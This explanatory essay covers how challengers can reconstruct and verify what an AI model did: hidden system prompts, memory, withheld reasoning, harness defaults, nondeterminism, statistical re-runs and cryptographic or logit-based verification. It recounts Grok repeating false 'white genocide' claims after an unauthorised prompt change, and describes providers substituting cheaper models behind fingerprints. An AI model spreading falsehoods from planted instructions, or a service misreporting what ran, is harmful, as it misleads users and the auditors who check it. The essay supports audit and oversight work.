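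On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and AI systems did. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that this account includes human instructions, decisions and warnings. Prosecutors may also ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

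The memo is guidance for prosecutors on how to judge a company's compliance programme, and their judgement can influence whether they bring charges. It creates no new legal duty and does not require any particular kind of record, but poor records could count against the company when prosecutors assess its programme. Under most statutes, though, a weak programme does not by itself prove that anyone had the state of mind a crime requires. Records that met the memo's standard would help show what people asked, what the system did and how people responded, but not necessarily what caused the system to act as it did.

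Blanche's memo singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's choice of this arrangement was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Companies can have good reasons for choosing it. For example, the court in *Morgan* barred the parties from uploading confidential material to mainstream AI platforms unless, among other conditions, the provider allowed them to delete it. Zero data retention affects only the provider's copy, so a company can still save the prompts and outputs on its own systems.

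## Finding what shaped the output but is missing from the record

A company that saves every prompt and output on its own systems may still have only a small part of what the model received. In the pump example, the analyst typed a question and pasted in email 212. The table below lists what the assistant's software could have added or changed before she saw the answer "Not relevant". It describes common arrangements, and products differ.

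| Added or changed | Who can see it | In the user's export? | How a challenger could be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider or deployer | Usually not | A provider's instruction looks like the model's own tendency |
| Memory and saved preferences | The user, through settings | Perhaps, as they stand on the export date | A personalised answer looks like the one anybody would get |
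| Earlier turns, cut or summarised | The user sees only the full chat | The full chat, unless deleted | The model seems to have had text that the software dropped |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | The user, often only as links | Often only in part | The model seems to have read a whole document |
| Default settings | Developers, more than chat users | Rarely | The challenger assumes the wrong settings |
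| Routing between models | Provider | Sometimes, as a model name | Two models look like one |
| Filters | Provider | Only the resulting message | A blocked answer looks like the model's decision |
| Hidden reasoning | Provider | A summary at most | A short answer looks like a quick one |
| Parsing by the harness | Whoever runs the harness | Not if they kept only the label | A default looks like a choice |

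An export is still better than copied text. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a ZIP file that contains their conversations in a machine-readable format. The export can't recover chats the user has already deleted. In a ChatGPT workspace run by a university, members can export their data only if they have the right permissions, so a challenger may have to ask the administrator.

### Instructions the user never saw

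On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok made these false statements for several hours, and that they were unrelated to users' questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt which, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

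A challenger with the basic record of one such conversation would see an ordinary question, a bizarre answer, and nothing that explains it. The fault was easy to notice because many people got the same off-topic answer on the same day. A subtler instruction, such as one to give little weight to short messages, would produce mistakes that look ordinary. If the analyst's assistant had received that instruction, her entry for email 212 would look the same as it does now.

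xAI responded by publishing its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating them by hand. A published prompt is therefore good evidence of what a company meant to disclose, but the text in use at a particular hour may have been different.

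Asking a chatbot for its instructions is an unreliable way to recover them. According to Grok's replies to users in May, its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" story as real. That fits xAI's account, but a model can also output a plausible instruction that was never in its prompt. Even a word-for-word system prompt may belong to a different model. Willison noted that text obtained from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web.

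The main providers differ in how much they publish. Anthropic's *System prompts* page lists one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model. That version applies only to certain chats that don't use web search, and the page omits the versions for all other chats. Some models have several dated entries, so a challenger can look for the one in force when the user got the answer, but first needs to know whether web search was on.

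According to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, OpenAI's main public document on system instructions is the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The models are also meant to follow any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so a challenger cannot learn from the Spec what text came before a particular prompt. OpenAI does publish the base instructions for its coding agent Codex, and Willison has quoted them from the public code.

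### Hidden text in the API

Anthropic's updates to the system prompts in its apps don't apply to its API, so a challenger who sends the analyst's prompt through the API gives the model a different context from the one it had in the app. API requests can also include hidden text, because Anthropic automatically adds a special system prompt when a developer lets Claude use tools.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found hidden text in OpenAI's API with a simple test. He sent GPT-5 the words "current date" and it returned the correct date, "2025-08-15". He then added his own system prompt, "speak french", and got the right date in French. A model has no clock, so the date must have come from text he hadn't sent. A developer's post, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, reproduces what appears to be a longer hidden prompt for the later GPT-5.2. That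 prompt covers formatting, tone and length, including an instruction to be "concise and information-dense".

A hidden date can change what a model does. One team tested GPT-5 mini in a simulated business set in August 2026. The model detected that its hidden date was in September 2025 and began to question other parts of the simulation. In the pump example, the analyst asked whether an email was relevant to what the company knew "before April", without giving a year. If the system prompt contained the date, 14 September 2026, the model could infer which April she meant. The same words sent in 2027 might refer to a different April.

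### Memory, earlier turns and retrieved documents

Many assistants save facts about their users and insert them into later conversations. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on systems that keep such information. It warns that a stored preference can silently set the options an agent uses when it calls a tool. An old summary can also override new evidence because the software's search ranks it higher.

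Suppose the analyst told her assistant in June that she didn't want to be bothered with emails about scheduling, and it saved that preference. In September it might label email 212 not relevant for that reason. Her record would contain the September prompt but not the June preference. A challenger could ask to see her saved memories, but OpenAI lets users delete individual memories, and the list may have changed since September.

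Sharing a task with a colleague doesn't fill in what the record is missing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a shared scheduled task leaves out the creator's saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and data from connected apps, and the colleague runs it with their own account. This protects the creator's privacy, but the same prompt can then run with different material for each person.

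An export can also contain more of the earlier conversation than the model received. If the analyst pasted all 400 emails into one long chat, the software may have dropped or summarised the first ones to make room. Suppose email 5 explained that "the pump people" were repairing a leak. A challenger who read the whole chat might conclude that the model had ignored email 5, when the software had already removed it. If the analyst instead started a new chat for each email, the model didn't have email 5 when it read the later ones. Her record doesn't show which she did. Judge McMahon's suggestion that ChatGPT had picked up what the DOGE employees wanted also depends on whether their prompts shared a chat, which is missing from that record too.

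Someone challenging a conclusion based on retrieved documents needs the search query and its results as well as the name of the tool. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes an agent that handled the same faulty financial record three times. It used the same four tools in the same order and chose "escalate" every time. In the first run, it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. The three runs would look identical in a log of only tool names and decisions, even though the agent made its first decision without that precedent.

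Even a full list of what the model received doesn't show which items influenced the output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from material that influenced it. For example, a false memory can lead an agent to act without giving it a good reason to. Someone challenging an answer therefore can't assume that it came from a sound document just because that document was in the context.

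### Settings, routing and filters

Users often leave settings at their defaults, so nobody writes them down. One such setting is reasoning effort, which guides how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the default depends on the model and is "medium" for GPT-5.5. If a record gives no effort level, a challenger has to find out that model's default at the time.

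The software may also choose the model. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 Auto sent each question to either GPT-5.1 Instant or GPT-5.1 Thinking, and Willison noted that Auto was not available through the API. A log entry that lists only "GPT-5.1" doesn't identify which model answered. A separate problem is that a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

Filters can stop an answer or lead the software to switch models. Claude's API marks some refusals with a category, but a user who saves only the visible text loses that mark. An application may then pass the conversation to another model, which can't always read the first one's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the reasoning from earlier turns. Someone challenging the conclusion would see a continuous chat, even though a different model wrote the later answers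 with less material to work from.

### Reasoning that the provider withholds

OpenAI introduced hidden reasoning with its o1 models in September 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Its API still does not return the raw reasoning of its hosted models, and it returns a summary only if developers ask for one. It does return the number of reasoning tokens. In one of OpenAI's sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so a user who saved only the visible answer would have about 14% of what the model wrote.

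Anthropic doesn't return Claude's raw reasoning under any setting. The API can return a summary written by a different model, but for newer Claude models it does so only if the developer requests it. If a step is missing from the summary, someone challenging the conclusion can't tell whether Claude skipped it or the summarising model left it out. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon, also says that the summarising model's prompt may change.

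A missing reasoning summary is weak evidence that the model did not reason. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply describing OpenAI's internal position confirmed that the o3 model sometimes returned no summary even when a developer had asked for one, especially if the request included tools. The token count is a better guide to whether the model reasoned.

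The full reasoning is sometimes available. Amazon's guide tells customers who want it for Claude 4 models to contact their account team. People who run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models themselves can read and save the raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Reading that text cannot show whether it reflects what produced the answer.

### Defaults that look like decisions

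The missing influence can also come from the user's own software. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI models on two invented financial tasks. In one, an agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate a transaction alert. In the other, it had to fix, escalate or quarantine a faulty data record. The harness, the software around the model, searched the model's text for one of the allowed decisions. If it found none, it wrote "investigate" for the first task or "quarantine" for the second. The stored records did not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model had made.

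One faulty record contained a negative trade price, and the stored decision was "quarantine" in all three runs. This agreement may not reflect the agent's judgement, because the harness would have filled in "quarantine" if the agent ran out of turns before giving a decision. The agent made five tool calls in each run and was allowed only five turns, so it could have run out if it made one call per turn. In the first run, it had called the tool for escalating to a human. The stored records don't show whether the agent ever chose to quarantine anything.

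Defaults like these can make a model seem more reliable than it is. On the data task, the stored decision for Claude Sonnet 4 was the same across all three runs in 84% of cases, but an unknown share of that agreement may come from the harness storing the same default each time.

The harness also lost evidence. When the decisions on a case differed between runs, it rewrote the logs with empty lists in place of the tool outputs. A challenger would most want to see the tool outputs in those cases, and could easily mistake an empty list for a search that found nothing. The logs for Claude also recorded a temperature of zero, but the harness had never sent that setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the provider's default. A challenger can sometimes catch this kind of error from the provider's documentation. For example, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request with a non-default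 temperature, so a log of a successful Opus 5.5 request at temperature zero must be wrong.

Comparing several logs from the same harness may not reveal what is missing. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the logs of 48 runs. The logs of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because each was missing the same calls. Checking for the names of required tools exposed the deletion in only 24 of the 48 runs. Comparing each log with a second record, made as each tool finished, exposed it in all 48 and raised no false alarms. But both records came from the same program, so a fault that affected both could still go unnoticed.

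The same paper has an example from simulated banking. The harness was meant to ask a model to approve certain changes before the agent could make them, but it automatically withheld approval whenever the input exceeded 90,000 bytes. In one version of the experiment, the model asked for approval was the same one that ran the agent, and 71 runs ended because of three denials. In 67 of those runs, the size limit caused all three denials, and the harness never asked the model to judge any of the proposals. Khatchadourian's logs recorded denials caused by the size limit separately from denials by the model. If they had recorded only "denied", a reader would naturally have thought that a model had considered and rejected each change.

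The analyst's entry for email 212 is better than a bare label in this respect because it includes the sentence about rescheduling a lunch. If she had used a script and kept a spreadsheet of 400 labels, a challenger would need the raw outputs and the parsing code to find out how many of them came from the model.

### Secrecy and what could replace it

Providers have reasons to keep some of this text private. Someone who can read the instructions for refusing dangerous requests may find it easier to get around them. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have spent months on its system prompt, which a competitor could copy in seconds. For keeping reasoning private, Anthropic cites preventing misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company shows only summaries "for safety". Providers also have an obvious commercial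 motive, since a rival could train its own model on the raw reasoning.

The arguments for keeping a system prompt secret are much stronger against publishing it than against showing it to one expert. Courts already let the other side's lawyers and experts read trade secrets under a confidentiality order, and a judge could treat a system prompt the same way. However, the provider would need to have kept the version that was in use, and a journal reviewer or sceptical colleague couldn't ask a judge to order access.

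A fingerprint could help with the first of these problems. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second text that gives the same code. When the provider sends an answer, it could include the code

$$c = H(r \,\|\, s)$$

where $s$ is the hidden text, $r$ is a long random string that the provider keeps secret, $\|$ means joining the two together and $H$ is the hash function. The random string stops people from working out a short prompt by guessing. If a dispute arises, the provider gives $r$ and $s$ to an expert in confidence, and the expert recomputes $c$. A match means that the provider has not changed the text since it issued the code.

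Users could also compare codes from different days to see whether the hidden text had changed, provided the company reused the same $r$. The company would have to leave the current date out of the text it hashes, or the code would change every day. Khatchadourian points out that a hash like this can reveal that something changed, but can't explain the change without the text itself. The code also can't show what the model received if the software computes it from one prompt and sends another, much as xAI's published prompts differed from the ones it was running. To prevent this, the program that sends the request would have to compute the code from the exact text it sends. Wang and colleagues reviewed agent systems and found that few were reported to have any protection that would reveal tampering with a log.

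Developers may already have an encrypted copy of a model's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, in a field called "signature", and OpenAI's can return an encrypted copy on request, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning in a later turn. A developer who saves the whole response, not just the answer, also saves this copy. Only the provider can decrypt it, so a court would need the provider's help to read it, and the provider would need to have kept the key.

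## Running the same prompt again

Once a challenger has gathered as much of the context as they can, they can go through the recorded work again in two ways. Playback steps through the recorded outputs without calling the model. Re-execution sends the recorded input to the model and compares the new output with the recorded one. People call both "replay", so a challenger should ask whether the software made any new model calls. If it didn't, the replay can't show whether the same input would give the same answer again.

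### Playback

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that makes playback exact. ActiveGraph logs everything an agent does and saves each model response under a hash of the whole request. During playback, the agent's code runs again, and when it makes a request with a matching hash, ActiveGraph returns the saved response. In the bundled demonstration, an agent researches three companies and writes investment memos. The run has 671 events and 103 model calls, but every response comes from a file, so anyone can repeat it offline in under thirty seconds and get an identical log.

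In its strict mode, ActiveGraph compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. This is a good test of the software around the model. For example, it would expose code that depends on the time of day.

A perfect playback shows only that the log is consistent with itself. Suppose the pump analyst's assistant had labelled email 212 "Relevant", and someone changed the saved response to "Not relevant", along with every later event that depended on it. The request would still have the same hash, so playback would return the false label and match the log at every step. Nakajima writes that determinism here is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". A reader of the log could still be misled, because a sample entry marks a request to a Claude model as "deterministic", with a temperature of zero. That entry records a setting and doesn't mean that Claude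 would give the same response twice.

### How sampling changes the answer

Running the same prompt again can give a different answer because the software usually picks tokens at random. Their probabilities come from scores called logits, which the model computes for every possible next token. The table uses invented probabilities for the first token of the answer about email 212.

| First token | Probability at temperature 1 | Expected in 20 runs | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Expected in 20 runs |
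|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 0.65 | 13 | 0.82 | 16.4 |
| "Relevant" | 0.30 | 6 | 0.175 | 3.5 |
| "Unclear" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The analyst's record doesn't give the temperature. If her assistant used 1 and a challenger reran the prompt at 0.5, the challenger would find the label more repeatable than it was for the analyst.

A recorded seed would remove this source of variation. Most modern serving software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, and the seed determines the noise. SGLang, a widely used serving program, accepts a separate seed for each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But the same noise gives the same token only if the logits are also the same, and they can change slightly between runs.

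### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the seed doesn't matter. The answers can still vary because of rounding. Computers store logits, and the numbers used to compute them, in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition is rounded to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total.

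Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004 and rounds that to 1000. The other two 4s disappear in the same way, and the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 1000, the second pair makes 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is, because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the chip splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four such requests, each unit can take whole sums and add $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. A user's logits can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even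 though none of their text enters the user's context.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect. The team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The team then changed the computation so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size. With this batch-invariant version, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

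Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so most readers would not mind the difference. But a challenger who demanded identical text would have called nearly every re-run a failure, because two of the original outputs had less than an 8% chance of being reproduced word for word.

Other differences could change what an agent does. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, gave a model 188 requests that called for a software tool. In two of them, changing only the batch changed the instruction the model sent to the tool. They also traced a case where a single logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which swapped the two top-ranked tokens and made the rest of the text diverge.

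*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often a change of batch size altered the next token, counting only up to the first difference in each output. The rate ranged from 0.32% to 1.27% across five models and three kinds of task. If every token had a 0.5% chance of changing, a 200-token answer would be unchanged only 37% of the time. But changes happen where two tokens are nearly tied, so the average rate is a poor guide to whether a particular answer will change. The 1,000 Feynman outputs, for example, were identical for the first 102 tokens. The label for email 212 could change at temperature zero only if "Not" and "Relevant" were nearly tied.

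Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces the same outputs, but Qi and colleagues found an exception on Nvidia's H100 chip. A prompt running alone still gave different outputs on different runs, so batch size isn't the only cause of variation. The variation stopped when the researchers switched off one of Nvidia's standard software components.

### What exact repetition costs

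Batch-invariant computation is slower because the chip can't always use the fastest way to add the numbers. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS put the average slowdown in SGLang at about 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in how much text a server could produce. One user can also slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which adding a single request that needed exact repetition cut the whole batch's output by 56%.

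Newer methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and fill the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant methods. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the computation only for requests that need it. Their faster version took less than half as long as the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program.

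vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode for exact repetition, but it works better for some models than for others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent versions produced identical logits when the server's conditions changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every kind. When only the batch changed, vLLM's logits matched in 193 or 242 of 296 pairs, depending on which software component it used. A changed logit often leaves the chosen token the same, so the outputs would have differed less often. The team's own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 of its comparisons across seven models.

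These modes help a challenger only if one was on when the model produced the original answer. Whoever runs the server has to switch it on, so someone using a hosted chatbot usually can't. If no mode was on, a challenger who switches one on later will get the same output every time, but it may not match the recorded one, because nobody can recreate the batch in which the original request ran. The hardware and software may also have to match, because Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover different chips or software versions.

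### Designing a re-run

Since exact repetition is rarely possible, a challenger usually has to run the prompt many times and count the answers. They should decide beforehand what counts as the same answer, because choosing the standard after seeing the outputs can make almost any record look unreliable. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, treat two results as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps of the work use. For a program, those might include its tested behaviour and the outside software it depends on. For the pump emails, only the label affects the analyst's count, so the wording of the reason can vary.

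The re-runs should use the same snapshot, settings and system prompt as the original, as far as the challenger knows them. Each run needs a new chat, or the earlier answers will be in the model's context. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, since requests sent together may agree because of similar server conditions. Runs could also agree because of caching. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists returning a stored answer to a repeated request among the ways a provider could save money, and a challenger who received the same stored answer 20 times would have only one observation.

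Suppose a challenger runs the prompt for email 212 in this way 20 times and gets the recorded label, "Not relevant", 13 times. The observed share is 65%, but the underlying probability could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for it:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

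Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.65$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The challenger has shown that the assistant can give either label under the re-run conditions, but can't yet tell whether "Not relevant" is the more common one. If 65 of 100 runs gave the recorded label, the interval would narrow to about 55% to 74%, which would be enough to tell.

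The re-runs undermine the claim that the assistant's label is a dependable reading of the email, though neither result shows that "Not relevant" is wrong. An analyst who knew that about a third of re-runs would give the other label should have read the email herself.

If all 20 runs give the recorded label, the challenger can apply the $3/n$ rule used for a sample of rejected documents. The chance of any other label is then below about 15%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to about 1% takes 300 runs that all give the recorded label. A stable answer can still be wrong, as Copilot's was in *Matter of Weber*.

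The rule also applies when the recorded label never appears. After 300 runs without a single "Not relevant", the challenger can conclude that this label has a probability below about 1% under the re-run conditions. Someone may have altered the record, the original context may have contained something that the re-runs lacked, such as a saved preference about scheduling emails, or the assistant may have given a rare answer. If each of the 400 emails had a 1% chance of getting an unusual label, the record would contain about four unusual labels. A challenger who re-runs only the email with the oddest label is likely to pick one of those four, so it is fairer to re-run some randomly chosen emails as well.

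A temporary fault can also make a model give an answer that nobody can reproduce later. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Running those prompts again after the repair would probably not reproduce the answers, even though the users' records of them were accurate.

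Re-running many entries can reveal a pattern that no single entry would. Suppose the challenger finds 40 borderline emails, each with about a 65% chance of "Not relevant". If the analyst asked once about each email and kept every answer, her record should have about 26 "Not relevant" labels, give or take about six. The chance of getting 40 that way is $0.65^{40}$, or about 1 in 30 million. If her record does have 40, she may have repeated the question until she got the label she wanted, or her assistant may have had an instruction that the challenger's didn't. The re-runs can't distinguish these explanations, but they give the challenger good reason to ask for her full chat history and saved memories.

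### Checking a recorded output token by token

Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can feed the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together and compute, in a single pass, the probability of each recorded token given the text before it. For email 212, this would give the 0.65 for "Not" that 20 re-runs can only estimate. If the model reasoned before answering, the probability would apply only to that specific reasoning, and the challenger would need its full text.

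A very improbable token is a warning sign, but ordinary probabilities prove little, because a person or another model could have written equally plausible text. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a check using only average probabilities is easy to fool. They stored a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves money but makes the model less accurate. Then they adjusted the temperature until the average probability of its tokens matched the original's. After that, the check distinguished the two versions little better than chance.

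Their own method, Token-DiFR, also uses the seed. The verifier recreates the random noise and works out which token the software should have picked. If the recorded token $t$ is different, the verifier measures how far it fell short:

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ is its noise and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose "Relevant" has a total of 2.18 and the recorded token, "Not", has 2.10. The gap of 0.08 could easily come from rounding. If "Relevant" had 4.23, the gap would be 2.13, which rounding would rarely explain. At temperature zero the noise drops out, so the verifier doesn't need the seed.

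This approach must allow small differences in the logits because the model originally produced the answer one token at a time, while the verifier processes it all at once. When Qin and colleagues tested the effect of that change alone on Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's normal mode produced matching logits in only 53 of 384 comparisons. The chosen tokens are much more stable, and Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of them matched exactly.

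The table shows how well Token-DiFR separated altered set-ups from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the chance that a sample from the altered set-up looks more suspicious than an honest sample, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens compared | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
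| 30 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.56 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The honest samples came from several kinds of hardware, which made small changes harder to detect. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

A bare label is therefore too short to test by itself. The analyst's 400 outputs, at perhaps a dozen tokens each, would come to nearly 5,000 tokens, enough to check whether the claimed model produced the record as a whole. But the average could hide a change to one entry. Looking for single suspicious tokens can also flag genuine ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's settings would never have allowed about 1 in 2,500 genuine tokens, because a tiny numerical difference had pushed each past a cut-off. A genuine record of 5,000 tokens would contain about two of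 these.

Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's outputs were close to those of the reference model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the lower precision it advertised. The other three companies' outputs differed more. For two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the difference probably came from an older prompt format and system prompt. A verifier with the right model can therefore still get a poor match if it uses a different prompt format or system prompt from the company's.

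### Fingerprints made while the model runs

Providers can make short outputs easier to check by saving some of the model's internal values as it runs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a compressed fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with the same weights recomputes the values and allows for small differences. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, including a short added instruction to praise tacos, and raised no false alarms.

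Later tests of TOPLOC were less favourable. Karvonen and colleagues found that its standard threshold missed small changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a detection rate of 82.59% for TOPLOC in its own comparison and 96.02% for the method it proposes, which needs 2 bytes per token compared with TOPLOC's 8. These rates depend heavily on how subtle the tested changes are. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint method, Activation-DiFR, separated 4-bit weights from unaltered ones almost perfectly using just two tokens, so it could work even when the output is only a short label.

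A fingerprint of this kind shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the expensive one and save a valid fingerprint. To check which model generated the text, a challenger still needs the seed or a temperature of zero. The provider also has to save the fingerprint when the model runs, so the method can't be used on a record that contains only prompts and outputs.

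### When only the provider has the weights

Outsiders can't run any of these checks when the provider keeps the weights secret, as OpenAI does with GPT-5 and Anthropic with Claude. Song points out that the customer doesn't have the hidden context or the seed either. Song proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment, similar to the hash of a system prompt, that covers its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The provider would then attach a proof to each answer, and anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the secrets.

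The method tests randomly chosen parts of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. In trials on five models, it did not reject any of about 3.8 million honest pieces of computation. It is still slow, and one proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The default thresholds are also loose enough that a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. A threshold of 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof, and would still allow one changed token in a twelve-token answer. But the proof covers the exact answer the customer received, so the analyst couldn't edit her copy afterwards without making the proof fail.

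A customer can test a service without the provider's help by comparing many of its answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted AI models, reports that this kind of test used about ten answers per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across different kinds of change. The test measures how the service behaves now, so it can't confirm that a particular old answer came from the claimed model.

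The challenger has no trusted copy of a closed model and can only compare the service's current answers with answers saved earlier, such as the analyst's 400 outputs. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the model may have changed since September, the context may have been different, or someone may have altered the record.

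## When the model has been changed or withdrawn

A challenger who compares saved answers with new ones needs to know whether the name in the record still refers to the same model. A product name can refer to different snapshots over time, and so can an alias, a short name that developers send to the API and that the provider assigns to a snapshot. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest snapshot, and "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" was the name of a specific snapshot.

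A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or to a version that can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the 4.6 generation of Claude, names without a date, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", also refer to fixed snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists "chatgpt-4o-latest" as a snapshot, although the name pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time.

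The pump analyst wrote down "4.1", which is a product version. If the provider changed the model behind that number in October, a challenger who reran her prompt in December would be testing a different model without knowing it.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Even a fixed model snapshot can start to behave differently. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model name but can change the software around them, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

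In November 2023 OpenAI gave developers a way to notice such changes. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the system fingerprint, a short code that the API returned with each answer. The code identified the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that OpenAI's servers had used. If a saved answer and a re-run have different codes, the challenger knows that the configuration was different, but can't tell from the codes what differed or whether it affected the answer. They also can't use the old code to get the old configuration back from OpenAI.

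A new code doesn't always mean that OpenAI has updated the model. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported sending four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and getting one code three times and another once. OpenAI was probably running two configurations side by side. A matching code is also limited evidence, because Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, doesn't guarantee identical answers even when the developer repeats the seed and settings.

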